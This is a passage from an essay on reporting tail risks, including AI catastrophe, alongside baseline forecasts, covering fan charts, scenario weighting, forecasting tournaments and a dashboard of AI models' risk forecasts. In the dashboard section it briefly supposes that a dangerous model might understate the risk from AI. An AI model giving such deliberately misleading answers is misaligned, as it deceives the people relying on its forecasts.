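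A better test is whether the forecasts are too high on average. An error of 5.9 points in 12% of years adds about 0.7 points to the average error over all years. An economist publishing means would offset this by forecasting slightly too little growth in ordinary years. Charts by An and colleagues suggest that economists don't do this enough. Averaged over all years, the forecasts start at about 3% for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones, then drift down over the next 24 months. Means shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, so the early forecasts look more like descriptions of a normal year. But some of the drift may be bad luck, because the Great Recession hit many countries at once.

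Economists also missed booms. Their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year. An and colleagues think this makes a lack of information a more likely explanation than a lack of incentive to predict recessions, such as when forecasters fear looking foolish after a false alarm. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results.

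### Whether the ranges were too narrow

The Bank of England's fan charts show a range around its central forecast, shading the middle 90% of possible outcomes and leaving the other 10% blank. Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, compared the charts' two-year-ahead growth forecasts with outcomes from 2005 to the third quarter of 2020, a period that includes the financial crisis and the first pandemic lockdown. If the bands were right, about six of those 63 quarters should have fallen outside them, and a share as far from 10% as the actual one would arise only about 3% of the time.

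A range can fail this test by being too wide as well as too narrow, so the result doesn't prove that the bank was overconfident. Mitchell and Weale also fitted a bell curve to all the bank's past errors, and it failed because it was too wide. Adding the eight quarters up to the first lockdown raised the curve's standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. When they fitted the curve only to the middle 90% of errors, adding those quarters raised the standard deviation only from 1.3 to 1.4. This is a good argument for keeping extreme events out of the estimate for ordinary years, provided the forecaster still says how often they happen.

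Mitchell and Weale built 70% ranges for the United States from Federal Reserve staff's forecast errors over the previous 20 years. These ranges passed the test for 1994 to 2014, despite the financial crisis. But even an accurate 70% range does not show how bad the other 30% of outcomes might be.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the Bank of England's inflation ranges were fairly reliable and its growth ranges less so. Statistical models based on financial conditions and global credit forecast the tails of growth somewhat better at horizons of a year or more. However, even in these models, which were designed for tail risks, Aikman and colleagues treated the biggest shock in the data as a special case by giving the pandemic quarters a separate term.

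The Bank of England's worst recent forecasting error was on inflation, and it came mostly from the assumptions behind the baseline. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the bank's mid-2021 forecasts. The bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of this error to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. The forecasts, made before Russia invaded Ukraine, had taken future energy prices from the markets. None of the alternative methods staff tested would have beaten the bank's forecasts over the past decade. But the assumptions don't explain all of the bank's errors. After 2022, its medium-term inflation forecasts repeatedly proved too low even though the energy shock was already known.

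McMahon, Naylor and colleagues found that the public consistently underestimates how uncertain forecasts are, and that fan charts help people form a more realistic view. The missed recessions were partly a result of this misreading, because a forecast of 3% growth didn't rule out a recession. But the Bank of England's growth ranges were also unreliable, so even a careful reader who used them would have been misled about the odds.

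### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-term questions as well as questions about disasters by 2100. By September 2025, its organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

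| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four AI results were better than either group thought likely. One such miss wouldn't prove much, since things with a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries. Four are stronger evidence, though they count for less than four independent misses because they probably shared a cause, faster progress in language models. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of almost 4, which is far stronger evidence than reaching 2030 without a catastrophe could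 give about the risk of one.

By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts were further off on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38. These misses don't support a general rule that forecasters expect too little change.

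Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For the same reason, a baseline forecast that leaves out rare events can look excellent for years and then fail badly when one of them happens.

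The institute also tested whether participants' accuracy correlated with how worried they were about catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term scores can't settle the tournament's dispute about extinction.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Todd, whose finding about superforecasters came up earlier, scored more recent forecasts, including his own. He had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, where he was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most other forecasters.

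| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
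| AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030, but it did so more than three years earlier. For two of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside the range he had given, both times because he had expected slower progress. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

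He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On the kind of curve they follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may even turn out too high. A moderate economic baseline has therefore held up well while forecasts of AI's abilities were far too low, which fits Moll and Imas's argument about slow economic effects. But Todd's scoring covers only one 18-month period, and he chose which forecasts to discuss.

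These misses concern the speed of AI progress, and they don't show that estimates of catastrophe are too low. The scores give forecasters a reason to change their probability of fast progress, but provide almost no evidence about how likely catastrophe is if progress is fast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow (the figures are invented). With a 20% chance of fast progress, the overall risk is 0.28%. If Todd's results persuade the forecaster to raise that chance to 60%, the overall risk rises to 0.64%. But if the forecaster has also watched AI improve quickly without a catastrophe, and therefore halves the 1% to 0.5%, the overall risk is 0.34%.

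### Bold forecasts that failed

People who predict extreme AI progress have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks what its makers call the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 they had settled five of the 12 on their list, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four all expected too much:

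- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The makers of the list chose predictions that had attracted attention, so its success rate of one in five can't be generalized to all bold forecasts. Some of the failed predictions were also wrong mainly about timing. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, but Hinton's error was larger.

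*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Measurable progress in 2025 was slower than it predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Anyone who reacted to the moderate forecasters' misses by believing the boldest predictions would therefore have overcorrected. None of the failed forecasts on either side was about catastrophe, so these scores don't favour people who are worried about AI or people who aren't.

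### Why nobody can score the worst outcome

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament hoped that prize money would help experts and superforecasters make good predictions. Money can't do this for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect it. A betting ticket that pays $1,000 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, however likely extinction is.

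The bet works better if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the worried person repays more in 2050 if both are still alive. Before ordinary interest, the sceptic breaks even at a repayment of $101 and the worried person at $111, so both would accept $106. But over 24 years, the gap between $101 and $111 amounts to only about 0.4 percentage points of interest a year. The sceptic might reasonably demand more than that just to cover the risk that the worried person goes bankrupt.

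A different problem with conditional forecasts is that many are never scored. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. At most one of these scenarios can happen, and the usual practice is to void a question whose condition isn't met. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, there is an 86% chance that nobody will score the forecasts for it. Respondents therefore have little incentive to answer carefully about the scenario that matters most for the tails.

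Records of extinction forecasts are also biased, because only survivors can check them. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 1% a year. Humanity then has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, and anyone who checks the record after that time will find no extinction. A forecaster who said 0% every year will have a perfect score, while one who correctly said 1% will have a slightly worse one.

The bias is much smaller for disasters that most people survive. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave plenty of people to settle bets and score forecasts. But such events are so rare that forecasters could wait centuries for a useful sample.

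### What interest rates can reveal

The bet between the worried person and the sceptic is really a loan, so the price of long-term loans may show what investors believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders would demand a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard approximation is

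$$r \approx \rho + x + \gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $x$ the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ the growth rate of consumption and $\gamma$ risk aversion in the sense used earlier. With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Raising growth to 10% gives a rate of 11%. So does leaving growth at 2% and adding an 8% yearly risk of extinction.

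Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or the markets were badly wrong.

The argument is much weaker for tail risks. Let $q$ be the chance that, before a loan falls due in $T$ years, AI has either killed everyone or made people so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them. At worst, the repayment is worthless in those futures and unchanged in all the others, so the amount people will lend in return for it falls by at most the fraction $q$. The yearly interest rate then rises by at most

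$$\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{T}$$

A 50% chance of such a future could raise the interest rate on a 30-year loan by as much as 2.3 percentage points. A 20% chance could raise it by up to 0.7 points, and a 5% chance by only 0.17. Government borrowing and central-bank policy can easily move long-term rates by more than that. Low rates are therefore fair evidence that most investors didn't expect AI to transform the world soon, but they can't show whether investors saw a 5% chance of extinction or none.

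Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth might consist partly of new goods, such as medicines that add decades of healthy life. People would then have a strong reason to save for them, so interest rates might not rise much even if everyone expected a boom.

People who fear extinction may not behave as the theory assumes either. Borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years would leave them badly off if they turned out to be wrong, because they would have to repay the debt. They might sensibly plan for the futures in which humanity survives, since savings matter only in those.

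Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found a reason for interest rates to rise even more. In his model, AI takes over paid work, and households that are richer when it arrives control more of the automated labour. Households therefore compete for wealth before the technology exists, which raises rates substantially. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

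Todd's results show that most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, and many investors may have made the same mistake. If they changed their minds and long-term rates rose, the rise alone wouldn't show whether they now expected a boom or a catastrophe.

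## How to report tail scenarios beside the baseline

Forecasters can tell readers what they left out and how likely they think it is, even though neither track records nor market prices can establish how likely the worst outcomes are. Central banks have done this for about thirty years, and some of their methods would work for AI forecasts.

### Fan charts and growth-at-risk

The Bank of England pioneered the fan chart in the 1990s, and forecasters usually set the width of its shaded bands from past errors. Bell, Chavaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* that almost three-quarters of the 25 central banks they studied published fan charts in 2025. Readers can see from these charts roughly how likely a recession is without a list of everything that might cause one.

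Because the bands come from past errors, one huge shock can widen them for years. Norway's central bank suspended its fan charts after the pandemic and brought them back only recently. A fan chart also works badly when the future could go one of two ways. Suppose an economist in 2020 expected growth of 6% with a vaccine and −4% without one, and thought the two equally likely. A fan centred on the average would be darkest around 1%, which the economist didn't expect in either case.

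In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found "significant conceptual problems" with the bank's fan charts and recommended dropping them. He also criticised the central forecast as "not a true (unconditional) forecast" because it rested on assumptions that the bank's own policymakers might not believe. In February 2021, for example, the bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government would stop paying furloughed workers' wages. Most people expected the payments to continue, but the government hadn't yet announced an extension.

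Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to publish alternative scenarios and, when it didn't believe its own assumptions, to add warnings "sufficient to penetrate media coverage". The bank promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). British economists had mixed feelings about losing the fan charts and gave scenarios only qualified support, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*. In experiments by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, fan charts gave the public a more realistic view of uncertainty, which is a good reason for those doubts. The bank still puts fan charts in its online data, with widths based only on past errors.

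Growth-at-risk addresses a different weakness of fan charts, which is that past errors can't warn of a danger building up now. Economists estimate how each percentile of next year's growth has depended on financial conditions, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. In its simplest form, the model for percentile $\tau$ is

$$Q_\tau(\text{growth}) = a_\tau + b_\tau \times \text{financial stress}$$

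with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each percentile. Suppose stress rises by two units (the numbers are invented). If $b$ is −1.5 at the 5th percentile, −0.4 at the median and −0.1 at the 95th, the bad outcome gets worse by 3 percentage points, the median by 0.8 and the good outcome by only 0.2. Studies of real economies find the same pattern, with financial stress affecting mainly the lower tail.

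The IMF has used the method since 2017, and the New York Fed has published such estimates since 2023. But most of these estimates look only one year ahead, and they don't show what would cause the bad outcome. In July 2019, the Federal Reserve's staff thought the risks were tilted to the downside even though their statistical estimates looked normal, according to Adrian and colleagues' study of how central banks handle risk.

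### Named scenarios

To report a named scenario, central bank staff choose a specific risk, work out how it would affect the economy, and publish the result beside the baseline. Bell and colleagues found that the share of central banks doing this rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025.

The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), written during the war in the Middle East, replaced the central projection with three scenarios. In Scenario A, energy prices fall back as markets expected and households cut their spending. In Scenario B, energy prices stay higher for longer. In both, inflation peaks at just over 3.5% and then returns to about 2%. In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, workers and firms respond by raising wages and prices, and inflation passes 6% in early 2027. The bank's policymakers voted 8–1 to hold interest rates.

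Readers of the summary could see what each outcome would look like, but not whether 6% inflation was a remote risk or nearly as likely as the other outcomes. Policymakers had presumably formed a view on that before they voted. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada had likewise published two scenarios about American tariffs without saying which was likelier, because it thought any single baseline would be falsely precise. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* had a central projection again, with scenarios alongside it.

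Forecasters also have to decide which risks to include and how severe to make them. Central banks rarely publish more than one or two scenarios at a time, and Bell and colleagues warn that choosing one risk can draw attention away from others that matter as much. Mild scenarios add little to the baseline, while severe ones may seem too unlikely to matter.

The assumed response also affects the result. In Bell and colleagues' model, a surge in demand would raise inflation by 2 percentage points if interest rates stayed on their planned path, but by only half as much if the central bank raised rates. They suggest publishing both versions. AI risk forecasters could likewise publish one figure for the case where governments respond to early accidents and another for the case where they don't.

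### Weighting scenarios to match a distribution

Fan charts and growth-at-risk give the probabilities of outcomes without describing how those outcomes would come about. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine them with scenarios, which describe how events unfold but not how likely they are. They applied the method to more cases in their 2026 study.

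The method starts with a reference distribution $p(y)$, the best available estimate of the unconditional forecast. The baseline and each scenario also have distributions, $p_0(y)$, $p_1(y)$ and so on. An analyst mixes these using weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1:

$$f(y) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, p_j(y)$$

The aim is to make the mixture $f$ as similar as possible to $p$. To measure similarity, imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from $f$ or from $p$, and then shows a statistician only the outcome. The statistician works out how likely it is to have come from each. On average, the probability given to the wrong source is

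$$\pi = \int \frac{f(y)\,p(y)}{f(y)+p(y)}\,dy$$

If the two distributions are identical, the statistician can only guess, so $\pi$ is 0.5. The further $\pi$ falls below 0.5, the more the scenarios have missed.

Suppose the only outcomes are recession and growth, and the reference gives recession a 30% chance. The chance is 5% in the baseline and 80% in a "crisis" scenario. The baseline alone gives a $\pi$ of 0.446. Giving the crisis scenario a weight of one third produces (⅔ × 5%) + (⅓ × 80%) = 30%, which raises $\pi$ to 0.5. If the chance of recession in the crisis scenario were only 20%, no set of weights could produce 30%, and the analyst could infer from the remaining gap that the scenarios were too mild.

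Adrian and colleagues add a rule that no scenario may have a larger weight than the baseline. They also add $0.05\sum_j \log \alpha_j$ to $\log \pi$, a small bonus for spreading the weights that stops any weight from falling to zero.

The method was tested on the Federal Reserve staff's scenarios from December 2007, with the two rival views of that month as references. The New York Fed staff saw a 25% chance of a shrinking economy, while outside forecasters saw a 7% chance.

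| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight using New York Fed staff | Weight using outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Three others | 0.9% to 1.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Gap below 0.5 | – | 0.070 | 0.048 |

Compared with the New York Fed's view, the mixture had too little probability in the lower tail, because even the credit crunch, the worst domestic scenario available, wasn't bad enough. A policymaker who saw this in 2007 would have had a reason to ask for a worse scenario. Compared with the outside forecasters' view, the scenarios weren't optimistic enough. The gap was smaller for the outside forecasters, though their assessment of risk was poorer, so a small gap is reassuring only if the reference is good.

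The weights also depend on the rules used to set them. The baseline and three scenarios are tied at 24% because no scenario could be weighted above the baseline. The "more room to grow" scenario alone would have matched the outside forecasters better than the whole weighted set, with a gap of only 0.031.

The method worked better in calmer conditions. For December 2018, with the New York Fed's growth-at-risk estimates as the reference, the gap was 0.008. The baseline got a weight of 48%, a mild upside scenario 15%, two mild downside scenarios together 30%, and a financial recession 7%. But when Adrian and colleagues used the Federal Reserve Board's estimates instead, the recession's weight dropped to 0.3%. They recommend publishing the results for every credible reference.

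They also warn that a scenario's weight isn't generally its probability. The two would be equal only if a single model produced everything and the scenarios covered every possibility without overlapping. A headline that gave the 2018 recession a "7% chance" would therefore be wrong.

When the scenarios leave a large gap, staff can write new ones or add an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide spread. A large weight on the backstop is a warning sign that the named scenarios have missed part of the risk. Central banks have begun to use the method. Staff at the Bank of England found that their three April scenarios covered about 87% of the inflation risk that businesses reported in a survey.

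The method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to build a reference distribution, whereas a growth-at-risk estimate draws on decades of recessions. Adrian and colleagues allow any distribution as the reference, including one based on a survey, so an analyst could use experts' estimates of catastrophe. But the weights would then mostly repeat those estimates.

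The measure of similarity also counts only probability, not damage. If a set of scenarios matched the reference perfectly except that it omitted a catastrophe with probability $c$, the gap would be

$$\frac{c}{2(2-c)}$$

For a 2% chance of extinction, this is 0.005, smaller than the gap for December 2018, which Adrian and colleagues call an excellent fit. The backstop wouldn't help much either, because its spread comes from the scenarios already on the list.

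### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It publishes the median answer from four of the most capable models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The threshold for a catastrophe is again 10% of humanity.

| Median probability | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
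|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Publishing forecasts for several horizons shows that the annual risk rises after the first year. The figures imply a risk of about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months until the end of 2030, 14 times as much as in the first year, and nearly 0.3% a year over the following two decades. Someone who saw only the 12-month figure might think the models forecast almost no harm from AI.

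The dashboard also has a conditional forecast. Each model predicts the top score in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. It then forecasts the risk assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of its prediction. In September, this assumption raised the median risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. Models can answer hundreds of questions like this, and can answer them again whenever the news changes.

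The Forecasting Research Institute says one reason to trust the forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. This is good evidence that models can forecast events whose outcomes people can check, but it is much weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes, for the same reason that human track records are.

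The median also hides a disagreement. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, so three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was far below them. The mean was 5.25%. The three similar answers aren't independent, because the models come from two companies and presumably learned from much of the same text, including published estimates by human experts. It is also awkward to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, because a company's training could shift a model's answer in either direction, and a dangerous model might understate the risk.

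The institute's human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, lower than the models' estimates. Nobody yet knows which are closer to the truth, so the dashboard is most useful as another forecast to publish beside the experts' and as a way to notice when the estimates change.

### Stories for underwriters

A dashboard can cover only dangers that somebody has thought to ask about. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the main obstacle to measuring AI risk. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first kind, and so puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero.

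One proposal is for one team to write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then receive a summary, and the teams repeat the process with new stories. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction.

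Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model. If $N(t)$ is the number of disasters in $t$ years and $Z_i$ is the loss from disaster $i$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

In the simplest model, disasters arrive at random at a constant average rate, and their losses come from the same distribution and don't depend on when or how often disasters happen. The expected loss over a period is the rate times the length of the period times the average loss. Suppose underwriters estimate that an AI-driven attack on the power grid would happen once in 500 years on average and cost $2 trillion (both numbers are invented). The expected loss is $4 billion a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 2%.

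These assumptions suit hurricanes better than AI. The danger from AI probably changes as the technology improves, and one disaster could make another more likely, or less likely if governments respond. Carpenter and colleagues extend the model to risks that emerge or change over time. No version of the model fits extinction well, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to insure.

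They also claim that the process can calm exaggerated fears, because an underwriter who has to price a detailed story may find that it needs an implausible chain of events. That is possible, but people tend to judge an event more likely once someone has described it. The proposal requires writers and underwriters to be separate, so authors can't grade their own stories, but a vivid story could still influence the underwriter. Underwriters could price a vague one-line version first, which would show how much the detail changed their estimate.

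The process is most useful for severe disasters that are still small enough to resemble something insurers already know, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic. Its stories could also supply the scenarios that the weighting method lacks.

### Planning without probabilities

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI forecasting for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They advise governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AI in a similar way.

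They suggest writing plans for several futures, including one in which human-level AI arrives very soon, and naming in advance the events that would force a rethink, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

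This advice avoids arguments about whether a risk is 2% or 6%, and a trigger works even if everyone's probabilities were wrong. But planners who give up probabilities still have to choose which futures are "plausible" enough to prepare for, and that is a judgment about probability that nobody else can inspect. They also have to decide how much to spend on each, and a government with money to prepare for only three of ten plausible disasters needs at least a rough idea of which are likelier.

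People may also ignore a scenario if it has no probability attached. A Bank for International Settlements survey of central banks found that interest-rate committees tend to focus on scenarios whose likelihood they can quantify. Commercial forecasting firms often attach probabilities to their scenarios because clients ask for them.

Forecasters can report a tail scenario alongside the baseline. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates amount to about 3% and 14%. Officials can test AI systems for this ability and use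 a pass as a trigger, and the two probabilities suggest how much higher the risk would be once a system passes.

### A one-page report

A forecaster could fit most of this on one page. The example below is a forecast of the American economy in the late 2040s, based on figures from the surveys already described. The baseline is a weighted average of what economists expect under slow and moderate AI progress.

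| Line | Main estimate | Disagreement | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: yearly growth, 2045–2049, if AI doesn't overtake people at most work by 2030 and no catastrophe happens by 2050 | 2.4% | 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate | Tax and pension projections |
| Chance that at least one condition fails | 17% | 14% to 29% | How far to rely on the baseline |
| AI overtakes people at most work by 2030 | 14% | 20% among AI experts | Retraining, unemployment insurance |
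| Growth if it does | 3.5% | 80% range of 1% to 7% | Tax and pension projections |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% among AI models | Emergency stockpiles, disease monitoring |
| Part of that caused by AI | 2% | 1.5% to 7.5% among AI models | Safety research, rules on releasing AI |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid | 5% | Not available | Whether to slow AI development |
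| Overlap: rapid progress and an AI catastrophe | 0.7% | Not available | Whether the same safeguards cover both |

The chance that a condition fails is about 17%. Adding the 14% chance of rapid progress to the 4.2% chance of a catastrophe would count futures with both twice, so the overlap must be subtracted. If progress is rapid, the panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and other causes add about 2%, which makes the overlap 14% × 7%, or about 1%. If catastrophes happened only in futures with rapid progress, the total would be 14%. Using the higher estimates in the table and assuming no overlap gives 28.5%. These figures are rough because they combine answers from different groups, but no plausible overlap would bring the chance close to zero.

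The page has no growth rate for a catastrophe, because output per person can hide mass deaths. A forecaster should report the deaths instead. The severity can decide what to do. Take the earlier example of a safeguard that costs 1% of output, or about $850 per American each year, and halves the risk of an AI catastrophe. Over 24 years it would cost $20,400 per person. With a life valued at $10 million, the safeguard is worthwhile if the initial risk $R$ satisfies

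$$\frac{R}{2} \times d \times \$10\text{ million} > \$20{,}400$$

where $d$ is the share of people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill everyone, the safeguard pays at any risk above 0.4%. The experts' 2% and the AI models' 6% both pass, so officials can act without settling which is right. If it would kill a tenth of people, the threshold rises to about 4%, and the disagreement determines the answer. A better version of the page would therefore add an estimate of how many people an AI catastrophe would kill.

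Government action needs a line too. The expert panel thought it as likely as not that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030, but nobody has estimated how much that would change the growth forecast. The line should read "not estimated", so that readers at least know the baseline doesn't include it.

### Precision, alarm and neglect

Such a page can make guesses look like measurements. A figure of 0.47%, for example, implies a precision that no forecaster has. Forecasters can reduce this problem by rounding to "about 1 in 200", saying whose judgment it is, and showing the disagreement next to it. Giving both odds and percentages also helps, since the public's answers change so much with the format. Baselines have the same problem, because a forecast of 2.4% growth in the late 2040s is no more a measurement than a 2% risk of catastrophe, although it looks more familiar.

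Listing disasters may also frighten people, and experiments suggest that naming a danger makes it seem more likely. Forecasters can counter this by including the chance that the danger doesn't happen, which experts put at 98% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. They can also include good tail scenarios, such as very fast growth. It also helps to keep the same list in every edition. Central banks add and drop scenarios from one meeting to the next, so readers may take a new one as a sign that staff have become more worried. With a fixed list, readers can judge whether worry has changed by comparing the probabilities between editions.

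Some alarm may be justified. If experts think there is a one-in-fifty chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, a page that leaves readers completely calm has probably failed to convey the risk.

Neglect is the hardest problem to fix. Most people will never see the page or its table, only a sentence from it in a news story. The condition and its chance of failing should therefore be in the same sentence as the forecast: "The economy will probably grow by about 2.4% a year in the late 2040s, but there is a one-in-six chance that a leap in AI or a catastrophe will make this forecast irrelevant." A journalist can still cut the second half, but would have to do so deliberately. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether readers would remember it, or officials would act on it, by showing different groups the two versions.
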